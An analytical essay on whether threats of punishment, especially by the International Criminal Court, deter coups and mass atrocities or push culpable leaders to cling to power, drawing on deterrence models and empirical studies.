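A small risk of punishment after success, by contrast, lowers the expected gain even when victory is assured. Above a success rate of about 89%, giving winners a one-in-ten chance of punishment reduces the expected gain more than doubling the penalty does. If that chance reached one in three, the expected penalty would cancel the value of power, and the attempt would not be worthwhile at any odds of success. Harsher penalties also become useful again once winners face some risk. With a one-in-ten chance of punishment,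 a penalty of 1,000 would deter everyone in this example.

Deterrence by denial lowers p, the chance of success. In the starting case, cutting p from 80% to 70% turns an expected gain of 32 into an expected loss of 2, even with the same penalty.

Real plotters have often had worse odds than these. Of the open coup attempts that Ku and Nzelibe count, 44% succeeded. With q at 0.8 and r at zero, an attempt at those odds makes sense only for someone who values power at least about as much as they dread punishment. Some plotters may well have felt that way. Others probably overrated their chances, enjoyed the risk, or feared what would happen if they did nothing.

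Ku and Nzelibe report that of 485 people who became political leaders in Africa before 1991, 59% died violently, were imprisoned or went into exile because of their political activities. Such a dangerous career may attract people who enjoy risk. By Becker's reasoning, these people would respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity.

### Leaders with nothing more to lose

The calculation so far assumes that a leader who does nothing is safe. Mears and Stafford point out that deterrence also depends on what people gain and lose by obeying the law, and people near the top of an unstable state can lose a lot. Suppose a general believes there is a one-in-five chance that a rival will take power and impose the same penalty of 300 on them anyway. Doing nothing then carries an expected loss of 60, and the threshold for an attempt falls from 0.71 to 0.53. Haiti's rival politicians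 may have been in this position.

Marginal deterrence means discouraging someone from committing a further or worse crime, which requires that crime to carry an additional penalty. If kidnapping and murder both carry a death sentence, a kidnapper has no legal reason to spare the victim, who may be the main witness.

Culpable leaders, those already responsible for atrocities and so with reason to fear trial, can be in the same position. If such a leader expects an 80% chance of the full penalty after giving up power, and the same chance after a failed attempt to keep it, the threshold falls to zero, and any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. The threat of trial that might have prevented the first massacre may now encourage the leader to hold on to power. OpenGlobalRights' *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice* reports that culpable leaders have been about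 six times less likely to go into exile since 1998.

One response is to hold some punishment back, so that a leader who stops killing or steps down is punished less than one who carries on. But a future leader who sees others treated leniently may expect the same, which weakens the threat against the first crime.

### Will anyone carry out the threat?

A written law can set C, but r and q depend on people. The credibility problem is that plotters will discount a threat if they doubt that those making it will still be willing and able to impose the penalty when the time comes.

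Ability is the more obvious difficulty. *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* (Apolte, 2015) gives a formula for how people decide whether to turn against a ruler. It closely resembles the condition above, but r is in effect zero because people are penalized only if the ruler survives to punish them.

Apolte's version also treats the chance of success as something that can change quickly. Each official guesses how many others will desert. The more desertions they expect, the less likely the ruler seems to survive, and the safer it becomes to desert too. Beyond a critical point, each desertion encourages more. The ruler could in principle stop this by threatening a worse punishment, but it might have to be so harsh that nobody could enforce it. An elected government facing a coup could have the same problem, because soldiers who think the plotters are about to win have more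 to fear from them than from the courts.

Other countries may be able to punish a leader but no longer want to. Before a coup, they lose little by promising to punish whoever carries one out. Afterwards, they may need the new ruler's oil, military bases or help in ending a war. Ku and Nzelibe describe this problem in the case of leaders whose cooperation is essential to peace. Their importance protects these leaders from most other penalties, so the threat of an international trial might add to deterrence. But prosecuting them could restart the fighting, which gives everyone a reason not to pursue the case.

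For this reason, a harsher threat may be less believable. If doubling the penalty from 300 to 600 makes other countries half as likely to impose it on a winner, say 5% instead of 10%, a plotter who is sure of winning still faces an expected penalty of 30.

For a threat to work, leaders must also believe that they will escape the penalty if they comply. A leader who expects prosecution either way has no reason to hold back. A successor's promise of amnesty may not reassure them, because courts can later undo it, as Argentina's Supreme Court did when it overturned Videla's pardon.

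### Leaders who do not weigh costs this way

Few leaders work out probabilities before they act, but Becker's theory does not assume perfect knowledge or rapid calculation. It can be useful if people merely tend to hold back when an act becomes more dangerous for them. Some violent leaders do seem to think about punishment. Dancy (2024), in *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention*, describes how the Afghan warlord Abdul Rashid Dostum called 90 commanders together in 2002 to explain that the International Criminal Court might prosecute them. This is evidence that they knew about the threat, but a leader can worry about prosecution and still order a crime.

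Overconfidence is a more serious difficulty, because the model depends on the plotter's own estimate of the odds. Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, attempted a coup in 1962 and failed because he could not win enough support in the army. The Soviet plotters of 1991 removed Mikhail Gorbachev from power for only three days. In the worked example, someone whose true chance of success is 50% should expect to lose 70 by trying. If they believe the chance is 95%, they expect to gain 83, and doubling the penalty still leaves them expecting to gain 71. Overconfident people give too little weight to any penalty that follows only from failure. Defences that make failure more likely may still defeat them, but will deter them only if they notice those defences.

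Ideological fanatics may value victory so highly that ordinary penalties hardly affect their choice. If V were 10,000 instead of 100, just over a 2% chance of success would be enough for them to act. Some fanatics also welcome death for the cause, so C is small or even counts as a reward. Japan's kamikaze pilots deliberately flew to their deaths. Islamic State fighters filmed themselves burning prisoners alive and distributed the footage, which suggests they did not fear prosecution. Ku and Nzelibe note a similar argument about suicide attackers, whom governments can stop only by physically preventing them from acting.

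But many members of fanatical movements are opportunists or are going along with the group, and a threat that would not deter the leader may frighten them. Even the organisers of mass killing often respond to circumstances, and many of those in Conley and Hazlett's study stopped the killing while still in power. This does not show whether fear of punishment played any part, but it suggests that such people do not ignore consequences altogether.

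Norms can restrain people who never consider the odds. Many officers would refuse to join a coup because they think it is wrong. Dancy distinguishes deterrence, which gives people more to lose by committing a crime, from expression, which communicates that the crime is unacceptable, and concludes that international courts prevent violence mainly through expression. If so, a trial can influence people who never feared being tried themselves.

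Unlike punishment, moral reluctance does not depend on the attempt failing, since a person who would be ashamed of overthrowing an elected government would be just as ashamed after winning. But people take their standards from those around them, and Ku and Nzelibe doubt that a distant court's disapproval matters much compared with the rules of a closer community. They compare that disapproval to a four-year sentence for stealing drugs from a gang that already kills thieves. A ruler whose circle regards a takeover as a national rescue may feel no shame. The norm against takeovers could still stop that ruler as long as the ruler needs soldiers and officials, if enough of them hold it and refuse to help.

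## Do international tribunals deter atrocities?

To measure the effect of international courts, researchers have mainly compared the number of civilians killed by governments and rebels before and after a court became involved. Several studies found that killings fell, but usually only under certain conditions, and researchers disagree about why. Nearly all the evidence concerns violence in and around civil wars, not attempts to seize power.

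### What the International Criminal Court can and cannot do

The ICC can prosecute anyone from a militia commander to a serving president, because its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, does not recognise the immunity that heads of state usually have. Its prosecutor can start a case without a government's request, but the court can act only when a country's own courts are unwilling or unable to. Judges can impose a life sentence but not the death penalty. The court has no police force, so it depends on governments to make every arrest. *Assessing the International Criminal Court* (Jo, Radtke and Simmons, 2018) reports that by early 2016 the court had issued 31 arrest warrants and convicted two people, both Congolese rebel leaders, and that eight suspects were still at large.

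The International Criminal Court might have no authority over an AI-enabled power grab. Overthrowing a government is not itself a crime under the Rome Statute, so the plotters would also have to commit a crime the statute covers, such as launching a widespread attack on civilians. The United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, are not members, so their citizens would normally face charges only for crimes committed in a member state. The UN Security Council can refer cases to the court regardless of membership, but either country could veto a referral.

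### Evidence that the court reduces killing

*Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (Jo and Simmons 2016) makes the most detailed case for deterrence. It covers 101 states that had experienced a civil war since 1945, along with 264 rebel groups, from 1989 to 2011. By 2011, 52 of the states had joined the court.

The yearly counts of civilians deliberately killed by government forces or rebels come from a database built from media reports and leave out bystanders who died in battles. Governments killed 34 civilians a year on average, excluding Rwanda in 1994, and rebel groups killed 83. Governments killed civilians in 27% of the years with a civil war and 3% of the others, or about one in ten overall, so the results for governments depend on a fairly small number of violent years.

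Jo and Simmons measured exposure to the court in three ways:

- whether the state had joined;
- how many preliminary examinations, investigations and arrest warrants the prosecutor had announced worldwide, averaged over three years;
- how far the state had written international crimes into its own criminal law, on a scale from 0 to 3.

They included national laws because the court encourages states to try their own offenders. They then estimated how killing changed with each measure, controlling for other influences such as civil war, democracy and the strength of the legal system. The table shows how many deaths they would expect in a case that would otherwise have had 100.

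| Change in exposure to the court | Killed by governments | Killed by rebels |
|---|---|---|
| The state joins | 53 | No clear effect |
| One more court action a year | 57 | 83 |
| National law moves up one step | 61 | No clear effect |

These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for joining the court runs from about 32 deaths to 89. In a summary for OpenGlobalRights, Jo and Simmons advise against relying on the exact percentages, which depend on the data and the statistical model. They put more weight on whether the court deters atrocities at all and under what conditions.

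The result for court actions is also weak because the prosecutor's worldwide activity is the same for every country in a given year, so its effect is hard to separate from those of other global changes at the time. Jo and Simmons checked whether wars had become less deadly and found only a slight downward trend in battle deaths, but this does not rule out every other explanation.

Rebels seem to have ignored the court until it acted. Jo and Simmons suggest this was because rebels do not sign treaties, some had probably never heard of the court, and many could hide in rough terrain. An investigation or an arrest warrant gave them evidence that someone might pursue them.

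Some commanders also seem to have taken the threat seriously. Colombia's two main rebel groups wrote internal documents on how likely they were to face prosecution. Vicente Castaño, a leader of the country's right-wing paramilitaries, reportedly gave up fighting partly because he feared the ICC.

### Fear of prison and fear of losing support

Jo and Simmons distinguish two ways a court can deter. Prosecutorial deterrence comes from fear of arrest, trial and prison. Social deterrence comes from fear of losing legitimacy, support or aid. It can work even when a trial is unlikely, because donors and voters can withdraw their support without an arrest.

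Jo and Simmons measured pressure from foreign donors by weighting each country's aid by how much *The New York Times* wrote about the country, as a sign of donors' attention. Governments under more of this pressure killed fewer civilians if their states had joined the court, but it made little difference among states that had not joined. Joining also had little effect on governments that received no aid. Jo and Simmons acknowledge that self-reliant governments are therefore harder to deter.

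They found a similar pattern for human rights organisations, although the statistical evidence was weaker. In member states, each additional organisation was associated with three to six fewer killings a year. Elsewhere, the number of organisations had little relationship to the number of killings. One explanation is that by joining the court, a government publicly accepts a standard that activists and donors can hold it to.

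Jo and Simmons expected the same pressure to work on rebels who want recognition, especially secessionists, who need other countries to accept their new state. Secessionists did kill fewer civilians than other rebels. For well-disciplined secessionist groups, Jo and Simmons estimate that civilian deaths fell by about 18% after the court opened. But this drop is not statistically significant, so the evidence that the court restrains legitimacy-seeking rebels in particular is only suggestive.

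### Three conditions from the Yugoslav wars

The judges at Nuremberg tried leaders whose country the Allies had already occupied. The Security Council created the Yugoslav tribunal in 1993, during a war, partly in the hope of restraining people who were still fighting. Two years later, Bosnian Serb forces murdered around 8,000 Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica.

The political scientist Jacqueline McAllister explains in The International Security Podcast's *Deterring Wartime Atrocities and the Yugoslav Tribunal* (2020) that armed groups in Croatia and Bosnia did not believe the tribunal would pursue them. Its staff struggled to enter the war zones safely, and nobody arrested a suspect there during the fighting. Wesley Clark, who commanded NATO forces during the later war in Kosovo, recalls in the same episode that when American troops arrived in Bosnia, their government had already decided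 not to pursue suspects because it feared provoking more conflict. That policy changed in the summer of 1997, and Clark says NATO would then find and detain anyone the tribunal named.

McAllister argues that a wartime tribunal is most likely to deter an armed group when three conditions are met. Prosecutors need enough support from powerful states to pursue suspects. The group must rely on people with liberal values, who would abandon it over atrocities. Its leaders must also control their troops, since commanders who fear prosecution can do little to prevent atrocities if their troops disobey. *When Tribunals Deter Atrocities*, a summary of McAllister's research, describes case studies of 14 armed groups and hundreds of interviews with veterans and other witnesses. The tribunal had a notable effect only where all three conditions were met.

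In Macedonia, where ethnic Albanian rebels fought the government in 2001, the tribunal got involved early and had NATO's backing. Some fighters worried enough about war crimes charges to hold back from acts McAllister thinks they wanted to commit. But Macedonia's conflict was also the least violent in the region, so there may have been less to deter.

Kosovo shows that arrests alone may not deter atrocities. NATO had begun detaining suspects in Bosnia before Serbian forces drove out much of Kosovo's Albanian population, yet McAllister found no deterrent effect in Kosovo. Slobodan Milošević's government did not depend on liberal supporters, so under McAllister's theory the tribunal had little power to deter it.

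The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia eventually did much better than its early critics expected. Human Rights Watch (2018) reports that all 161 people it charged either faced justice before it or died. If the commanders at Srebrenica thought they would never be tried, they were wrong, but in 1995 the tribunal had given them little reason to expect a trial.

### Uganda and Congo

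The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group led by Joseph Kony, fought Uganda's government for two decades and abducted tens of thousands of young people. Uganda referred the conflict to the ICC, which announced the referral in January 2004. In October 2005, the court unsealed arrest warrants for Kony and four other commanders.

*Amnesties and International Indictments* (Broache 2010) counts violent incidents in northern Uganda in every month from 1996 to 2006. Violence rose after the referral and fell after the court unsealed the warrants. In the model with the most controls, there were about three and a half times as many incidents a month after the referral as before it, and about three-quarters fewer after the unsealing than before the referral.

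Broache suggests that the LRA may have attacked potential witnesses after the referral, or retaliated against a government that was increasing pressure on it. The warrants may then have convinced LRA leaders that the court could gather evidence despite the danger to witnesses. But other things changed too. Uganda launched a new phase of its military offensive in 2004 and later sent more troops to the north, and peace talks began in July 2006. The count also combines battles with attacks on civilians, and does not record who started them.

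Displacement may explain part of the decline in Uganda. Around the time the court unsealed the warrants, many LRA fighters moved to eastern Congo, where they were less likely to be caught. The group murdered more than 320 civilians there in a single attack in December 2009.

Jo, Simmons and Mitchell Radtke examined the same conflict using event data from the same source, but reached a different conclusion about 2004. They wrote in OpenGlobalRights that LRA violence rose after Uganda joined the court but fell once the investigation began in February 2004, the month from which Broache measured an increase. The two studies used different models, and their disagreement suggests that neither result is very secure.

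Researchers also disagree about Congo. Jo and Simmons point out that the M23 rebels promised to respect the laws of war after the ICC convicted another Congolese rebel, Thomas Lubanga, in 2012, and seem to have become more disciplined. But according to Dancy's review of the research, Broache later found that the conviction coincided with more atrocities and more recruitment of children. Violence declined after Bosco Ntaganda, a rebel leader wanted by the court, surrendered in 2013.

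### What happened in Kenya

Kenya joined the International Criminal Court in 2005. Two years later, politicians organised ethnic violence after the country's presidential election, driving hundreds of thousands of people from their homes.

OpenGlobalRights' *Lessons from Kenya* draws on interviews in Nairobi in 2015 with former officials, journalists, academics and leaders of civil society groups. They believed that Kenya's politicians had largely dismissed the threat from the International Criminal Court. Several said that when Kenya joined the court, its leaders did not realise they could end up in The Hague themselves. One said that Kenyans expected the court to deal only with "the worst of the worst". These accounts of the leaders' thinking are second-hand and were given years later, but they fit how the leaders behaved.

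The interviews are also evidence against social deterrence. Kenya's close aid and trade links with other countries in 2007 should have made its government sensitive to foreign disapproval, but its politicians still allegedly used violence to win power.

The ICC prosecutor named six suspects in 2010, including Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, who had backed opposing sides in Kenya's 2007 election. The two formed an alliance, reportedly in part to defeat the court, and won the 2013 election, which was relatively peaceful. Their alliance may have eased tensions between communities that had fought each other, and an ICC judge had warned that the court might issue arrest warrants for candidates who preached hatred. If the court helped keep the peace, it did so partly by leading two rivals to unite against it.

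Dancy adds that the charges helped Kenyatta and Ruto win by letting them campaign against foreign interference. In a poll from late 2011 that Jo and Simmons cite, nearly 60% of Kenyans had supported the court's involvement. Many voters evidently changed their minds or did not let the charges decide their vote.

None of the six cases ended in a conviction. Judges refused to send two suspects to trial in 2012. Prosecutors dropped the case against a third in 2013 and the one against Kenyatta in 2014, and judges ended the trial of Ruto and the broadcaster Joshua Sang in 2016. There were reports that Kenyan leaders had bribed, threatened or killed witnesses. Kenya itself prosecuted only a handful of low-level offenders. Future candidates could reasonably conclude that winning an election would help protect them from conviction.

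### Do prison sentences send a message?

Dancy tested which parts of the judicial process are associated with less violence, using data on countries worldwide from 1989 to 2020, excluding Rwanda in 1994. The model compares each country with itself over time, so permanent differences between countries cannot explain the results.

Neither joining the ICC nor coming under preliminary examination had a clear effect on the number of civilians killed. A full ICC investigation was associated with about 370 fewer civilian deaths a year in the country concerned, which is seven times the average number of deaths per country. Trials and prison sentences for a country's citizens were also associated with fewer deaths there, but the mere existence of a special tribunal, like the one for Yugoslavia, was associated with more.

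The figure of 370 probably overstates the effect of investigations, because prosecutors tend to open them when violence is unusually bad, and that violence would often have subsided without an investigation.

Dancy also found, more unusually, that prison sentences were associated with fewer civilian deaths even in other countries, both in the same region and worldwide. Trials had no such association. Dancy reasons that sentences come years after the first arrests, too late to add much to anyone's fear of being caught, so their effect must come mainly from the condemnation they express.

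This interpretation is plausible but hard to confirm. A sentence also shows that the court can secure a conviction, which might increase fear of punishment. The worldwide total of sentences can only rise, and it is the same for every country in a given year, so its apparent effect may reflect some other global trend. In the same model, more trials worldwide were associated with more killing. Dancy does not claim that the trials caused the killing, and the link between sentences and less killing may not be causal either.

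### The sceptics' case

Ku and Nzelibe doubt that the ICC adds much to the dangers violent leaders already face, because it needs states to cooperate and cannot execute anyone. Kate Cronin-Furman is also doubtful, arguing in *Managing Expectations* (2013) that the court is unlikely to catch most perpetrators and does not severely punish those it convicts. Snyder and Vinjamuri went further in *Trials and Errors*, writing that the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Central Africa "have utterly failed to deter subsequent abuses". They think amnesties and truth commissions have worked better, largely because these win the cooperation of powerful people.

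The low chance of capture is a more serious objection than the lack of a death penalty, given Nagin's evidence that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. Jo and Simmons reply that the right comparison is with the near-total impunity that came before, and that even a small risk of trial may change some people's decisions. They also cite the political scientist Michael Gilligan, who argued that a court can deter without arresting anyone, because it leaves leaders with fewer countries to flee to.

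Amnesties also have a mixed record. Uganda offered one to LRA fighters in 2000, and Broache found no sign that it reduced violence. But the government had repeatedly said that the offer excluded the top commanders, who had the most to lose by surrendering. In 2006, President Yoweri Museveni offered an amnesty to Kony himself. Peace talks followed but collapsed in 2008.

Jo and Simmons also accuse some critics of inconsistency for saying both that the court is too weak to deter anyone and that leaders fear it so much that they fight on to avoid it. But both claims could be true of the same leader at different times. Kenya's politicians apparently gave the court little thought in 2007, then tried hard to defeat it once they were suspects.

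In 2001 John Bolton, then an American official, mocked the idea that "bewigged judges in The Hague" could restrain people like Pol Pot. Dancy asks why Bolton campaigned against the court if it was harmless. Bolton may have wanted to protect American soldiers and officials, who travel widely and come from a country that cares about its reputation. The court could worry them and still have no effect on someone like Pol Pot.

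### States choose whether to join

Comparisons between members and non-members suffer from a selection effect, because governments choose whether to join. A government that has decided to treat its citizens better may join the court and stop killing civilians for that same reason. The comparison would then attribute the drop in killings to membership rather than to the earlier decision. Jo and Simmons consider this kind of domestic reform the most serious threat to their conclusions.

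To address this problem, they compared members with non-members that had similar characteristics, and they controlled for each country's history of trials, truth commissions, amnesties and peacekeeping. The results were similar. But these methods can't account for differences that no one has measured, such as a president's private intention to reform.

The bias could also make the court look less effective than it is. Earlier work by Simmons and Allison Danner found that two kinds of states were especially likely to join: peaceful democracies, which had little to fear, and states with weak courts and a history of civil war, which may have wanted to show that their promises of restraint were serious. The second group had a higher risk of atrocities to begin with, which a simple comparison would not account for. Some governments had other motives. According to Jo and colleagues, Uganda referred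 its war to the court hoping that prosecutors would pursue only the rebels.

Dancy found no clear effect of joining the court, which gives the sceptics some support on this point. The evidence on investigations is stronger, because governments usually cannot choose whether the prosecutor investigates them, and because Dancy found less killing when prosecutors acted, as did Jo and Simmons. But it is unclear who is deterred. Jo and Simmons found governments easier to deter than rebels, whereas McAllister's later research on African civil wars, which Dancy also reviews, found signs of deterrence only among rebels.

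### Enforcement in December 2026

The studies that found a deterrent effect cover years when the court was gaining members and opening its first cases. It is now under much greater pressure.

The ICC issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin, the president of Russia, in March 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children. In November 2024 it issued one for Benjamin Netanyahu, then prime minister of Israel, over the war in Gaza. Neither Russia nor Israel is a member of the court. Putin visited Mongolia in September 2024, and Netanyahu visited Hungary in April 2025. Mongolia and Hungary were both members and had a duty to arrest them, but neither did.

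The warrants still have some effect on travel. In August 2023, Putin stayed away from a summit in South Africa, another member of the court. The court may also have influenced Netanyahu before it charged him. Dancy reports that in 2019 Israel's foreign minister confirmed that Netanyahu had delayed demolishing a Bedouin village because he feared the prosecutor would intervene. But the delay was a small concession for Netanyahu, and the court's judges later found reasonable grounds to believe that he had committed war crimes in Gaza.

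The United States, which is not a member either, announced sanctions on the whole court on 9 October 2026. It had previously targeted individual officials, according to *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions*, an ICC statement from the body that represents the member states. The new sanctions take effect on 7 April 2027 and could cripple the court's work, van den Berg (2026) reports in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*. *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026) describes the court as in "survival mode".

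The United States and the International Criminal Court disagree over whether the court can try citizens of countries that have not joined it, including American soldiers. On 7 December the court's members unanimously approved terms for diplomatic contacts with Washington, hoping to delay or soften US sanctions (van den Berg, 2026, *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*). A state whose citizens the court might prosecute can therefore punish the court before it prosecutes them.

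Some members have also decided to leave. Burundi left in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019. Hungary announced its withdrawal during Netanyahu's visit, and the military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced theirs in September 2025. There has been no mass departure so far. The court had 125 members when Ukraine joined in January 2025 and 125 in December 2026. A withdrawal takes effect a year after a country gives formal notice and does not prevent a trial for earlier crimes, as in Duterte's case.

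## Does the threat of trial make leaders cling to power?

Leaders already responsible for atrocities may hold on to power because they fear trial. In *The Price of Justice*, Krcmaric (2014) argues that international justice has made this more common by removing the option of safe exile. In later work, Krcmaric adds that losing this option also deters other leaders from committing atrocities.

### What safe exile was for

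Idi Amin fled to Libya in 1979 as Tanzanian troops and Ugandan rebels marched on Kampala. His regime had killed several hundred thousand people, but he later settled in Saudi Arabia and died there in 2003 without facing trial. Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti went into exile on the French Riviera in 1986, and an American military plane flew Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines to Hawaii the same year.

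A losing ruler and the opposition may both prefer a deal in which the ruler steps down and goes unpunished, but the opposition can break its promise as soon as it takes over. Exile solved this problem because a ruler who moved abroad did not have to rely on that promise.

Krcmaric argues that prosecutors can now reach exiled rulers through the host country. A sitting ruler will use an army to resist foreign pressure, but a host has much less at stake and usually gains little from sheltering an exiled ruler, so even mild pressure may persuade it to hand them over. Other governments can promise not to apply that pressure, but they cannot bind their successors or an independent court. A ruler who foresees this may refuse exile even before anyone has brought charges. Rulers who have not committed atrocities can still retire abroad, since few people will press the host to give them up.

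Suppose a ruler facing a revolt has a 30% chance of keeping power, which is worth 50 to him, and a 70% chance of losing, which is worth −100. Fighting on is then worth 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 100 = −55. The table compares this with the value of leaving. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Value of fighting on | Value of leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exile is safe | −55 | 0 | Leave |
| Exile carries a 60% chance of a trial costing 100 | −55 | −60 | Fight |
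| Exile carries a 60% chance of a trial costing 50 | −55 | −30 | Leave |
| The trial costs 100, but defeat at home costs 200 | −125 | −60 | Leave |

The deterrent effect follows from the same numbers. A ruler who has not ordered a massacre can respond to a revolt by going into exile, which is worth 0. After a massacre, the ruler's best option in a revolt is worth −55. If the ruler expects a 20% chance of such a revolt, ordering the massacre lowers the ruler's expected payoff by 11, so a ruler who would gain less than that from the massacre will not order it. A ruler who orders it anyway will fight if a revolt comes.

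### Why Krcmaric starts the clock in 1998

In October 1998, British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former military ruler, while he was visiting London. They acted at the request of a Spanish judge. According to Krcmaric, no country had previously arrested another country's former leader for international crimes. Margaret Thatcher, a former British prime minister, warned that "all former heads of government are potentially at risk".

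Krcmaric treats the arrest as a shock to other leaders' expectations. Rulers in Africa or Asia had done nothing to bring it about, so if their behaviour changed soon afterwards, it may have changed because of the arrest. But other events in the same decade could also explain such a change. The end of the Cold War removed some of the superpowers' reasons for sheltering old allies. The Security Council created the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and governments adopted the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, three months before the arrest.

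To separate out the end of the Cold War, Krcmaric looked at 1989 to 1997 alone and again found no significant link between atrocities and exile. This is some evidence that the end of the Cold War does not explain the later change, but a real link could easily go undetected in only nine years of data. A statistical test for the sharpest break in the rate at which culpable leaders went into exile identified 1997, the last year before Pinochet's arrest. The test can date the change, but it cannot separate the effect of the arrest from that of the Rome Statute. Krcmaric discounts the treaty because it did not take effect until 2002 and gave the court no police, yet a later summary for OpenGlobalRights lists both events as reasons why 1998 was a watershed.

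Britain also let Pinochet go home in 2000 on health grounds, so other leaders might have concluded that prosecution was possible but far from certain. It seems safest to treat foreign prosecution as a realistic danger from about 1998, without attributing the change to his arrest alone.

### Exile, war and mass killing

Krcmaric's study of exile covers the world's leaders from 1960 to 2010, with one observation per leader per year. There are 5,257 observations before 1998 and 2,224 from 1998 on. The study counts a leader as culpable once state forces under that leader have deliberately killed at least 1,000 civilians from one group in a sustained campaign.

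Before 1998, culpable leaders went into exile about as often as others. Afterwards they were about seven times less likely to do so, while the rate for other leaders barely changed. The journal version, *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric 2018), puts the figure at six. Few leaders go into exile in any year, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, though its direction is much more certain. The margin of error in the 2014 estimates runs from one and a half times to more than 40 times, measured in odds.

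The result could still reflect a selection effect. If the danger of trial deterred cautious leaders from mass killing after 1998, those who went ahead may have been unusually reckless and would have fought on even without the threat of trial. Krcmaric modelled the decisions to kill and to flee together and found no sign of this, but the test works only if the model captures what drives each decision.

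The evidence on war is weaker. Krcmaric compared 268 conflicts between a government and a rebel group that began between 1960 and 1997 with 94 that began between 1998 and 2010. In the later period, a conflict under a culpable leader was about half as likely to end on any given day as a similar conflict under another leader. In the earlier period, it was about 20% less likely to end, a difference that could be due to chance. Both estimates are imprecise, so the gap between them could also be due to chance. Wars under culpable leaders may have lasted somewhat longer before 1998 too, perhaps because the hardest wars are also the most brutal.

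The third result, on deterrence, comes from *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), a doctoral dissertation in which Krcmaric found that leaders were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before. Unlike the exile study, which compares two groups of leaders within each period, this result only compares the two periods. Anything else that made governments less violent after the 1990s could therefore account for some of the drop.

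### Leaders with more to fear at home

Fear of foreign courts should matter less to a leader who would face a worse punishment from enemies at home. In the example, if defeat means execution and is worth −200 instead of −100, fighting on is worth −125, and even an exile that will probably end in a trial is better.

In *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?* (2017), the political scientist Alyssa Prorok found that active involvement by the ICC made civil wars from 2002 to 2013 significantly less likely to end, but only where leaders faced a relatively low threat of punishment at home. Prorok gives examples in Just Security's *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars*. Joseph Kony of the Lord's Resistance Army stayed away from the signing of a peace agreement in April 2008 because he feared arrest. The Congolese rebel Bosco Ntaganda walked into the American embassy in Rwanda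 in 2013 and asked to go to The Hague, apparently because rivals in his own movement were threatening his life.

Rebels may also respond differently from presidents. In *The Narrowing Path*, Kim (2024) studied 452 rebel leaders and found that those responsible for serious crimes were more likely to go into exile when their home country was more exposed to international justice. Kim argues that staying at home becomes more dangerous because a government bound by international law cannot easily offer them an amnesty. But 75 of the 91 who left went on leading their groups from abroad.

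### Gaddafi, Taylor and Compaoré

Krcmaric's book *The Justice Dilemma* (2020), which grew out of the dissertation, illustrates long wars with the case of Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, exile with Charles Taylor of Liberia, and deterrence with Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso.

Gaddafi fought until rebels captured and killed him in October 2011, although several countries had offered him refuge. The ICC had issued a warrant for him that June. Tunisia's Ben Ali, who had used less force against protesters, had chosen exile earlier that year. The contrast fits the theory that the threat of trial makes leaders cling to power, but Gaddafi had already vowed to die a martyr in a speech that February, days before the Security Council referred Libya to the court. *What shall we do with the bad dictator?* (Larcom, Sarr and Willems, 2014) says that British intelligence reportedly arranged asylum for him in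 Equatorial Guinea, which is not an ICC member, and that he allegedly changed his mind and accepted but died before he could leave. If so, he still had a refuge despite the warrant, though the warrant may have delayed his decision until it was too late.

Taylor's case at first seems not to fit the theory, because he accepted exile in August 2003, five years after Pinochet's arrest and two months after prosecutors made the charges against Taylor public. Rebels had surrounded the capital, and Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, said publicly that he would not hand Taylor over to an international court. The fighting stopped almost immediately. The legal scholar Michael Scharf thinks the deal may have saved tens of thousands of lives.

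The deal lasted less than three years. Some of the Western governments that had helped arrange it began to demand that Nigeria give Taylor up, and President George W. Bush refused to meet Obasanjo until it did. Nigeria handed him over in 2006, and he went on trial. Every ruler who has received such an offer since then has had a reason to doubt it.

Compaoré had ruled Burkina Faso for 27 years when crowds set fire to its parliament in October 2014 to stop him extending his rule. He resigned the next day and fled to Ivory Coast. Some protesters died, but there was no large massacre, and Krcmaric thinks Compaoré avoided atrocities so that he could still go into exile. Compaoré may equally have doubted that his soldiers would fire on such large crowds. A court in Burkina Faso later sentenced him in his absence to life imprisonment for his part in the murder of his predecessor, Thomas Sankara,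 but Ivory Coast has not sent him back.

Some exiled leaders remain safe because their hosts can ignore pressure. Krcmaric named Syria's Bashar al-Assad as a ruler who clung to power because he had nowhere safe to retire. When rebels reached Damascus in December 2024, Assad fled to Russia, which is strong enough to refuse any request to hand him over.

### The case for letting leaders go

If closing off exile prolongs wars, governments could end some of them sooner by offering leaders a safe way out. Snyder and Vinjamuri defend such bargains, arguing that "justice does not lead; it follows." In their view, a country first needs a political deal that restrains the people able to restart the violence, then institutions that can enforce the law, and only then trials. They credit amnesties with curbing abuses in El Salvador and Mozambique, and think South Africa's truth commission worked because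 it was linked to an amnesty. Namibia ignored past crimes while it carried out political reforms.

Peace held in these cases, but it is hard to know how much the amnesties contributed, because armed groups that are exhausted or have lost their foreign backers may stop fighting on many different terms. Snyder and Vinjamuri also say that amnesties work when governments implement them credibly, which is the hardest part.

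A new constitution can serve as a longer-lasting guarantee. In *Dealing with Dictators*, Albertus and Menaldo (2014) examined transitions to democracy from 1875 to 2004 and found that dictators who left behind a constitution they had created were less likely to be severely punished. Pinochet's constitution let him remain head of the army until 1998 and then become a senator for life. It largely protected him until he travelled to London, where he was arrested.

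However, these leaders' protection may come from power rather than from the document. In *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar*, Fearon and Francois (2026) argue that constitutional vetoes are not enough by themselves, and that old elites allow elections when they keep real control. Myanmar's generals let an elected government take office in 2016 but kept command of the army, and they took back full power in 2021. Old rulers may therefore feel safe enough to leave office only if they can still return to power.

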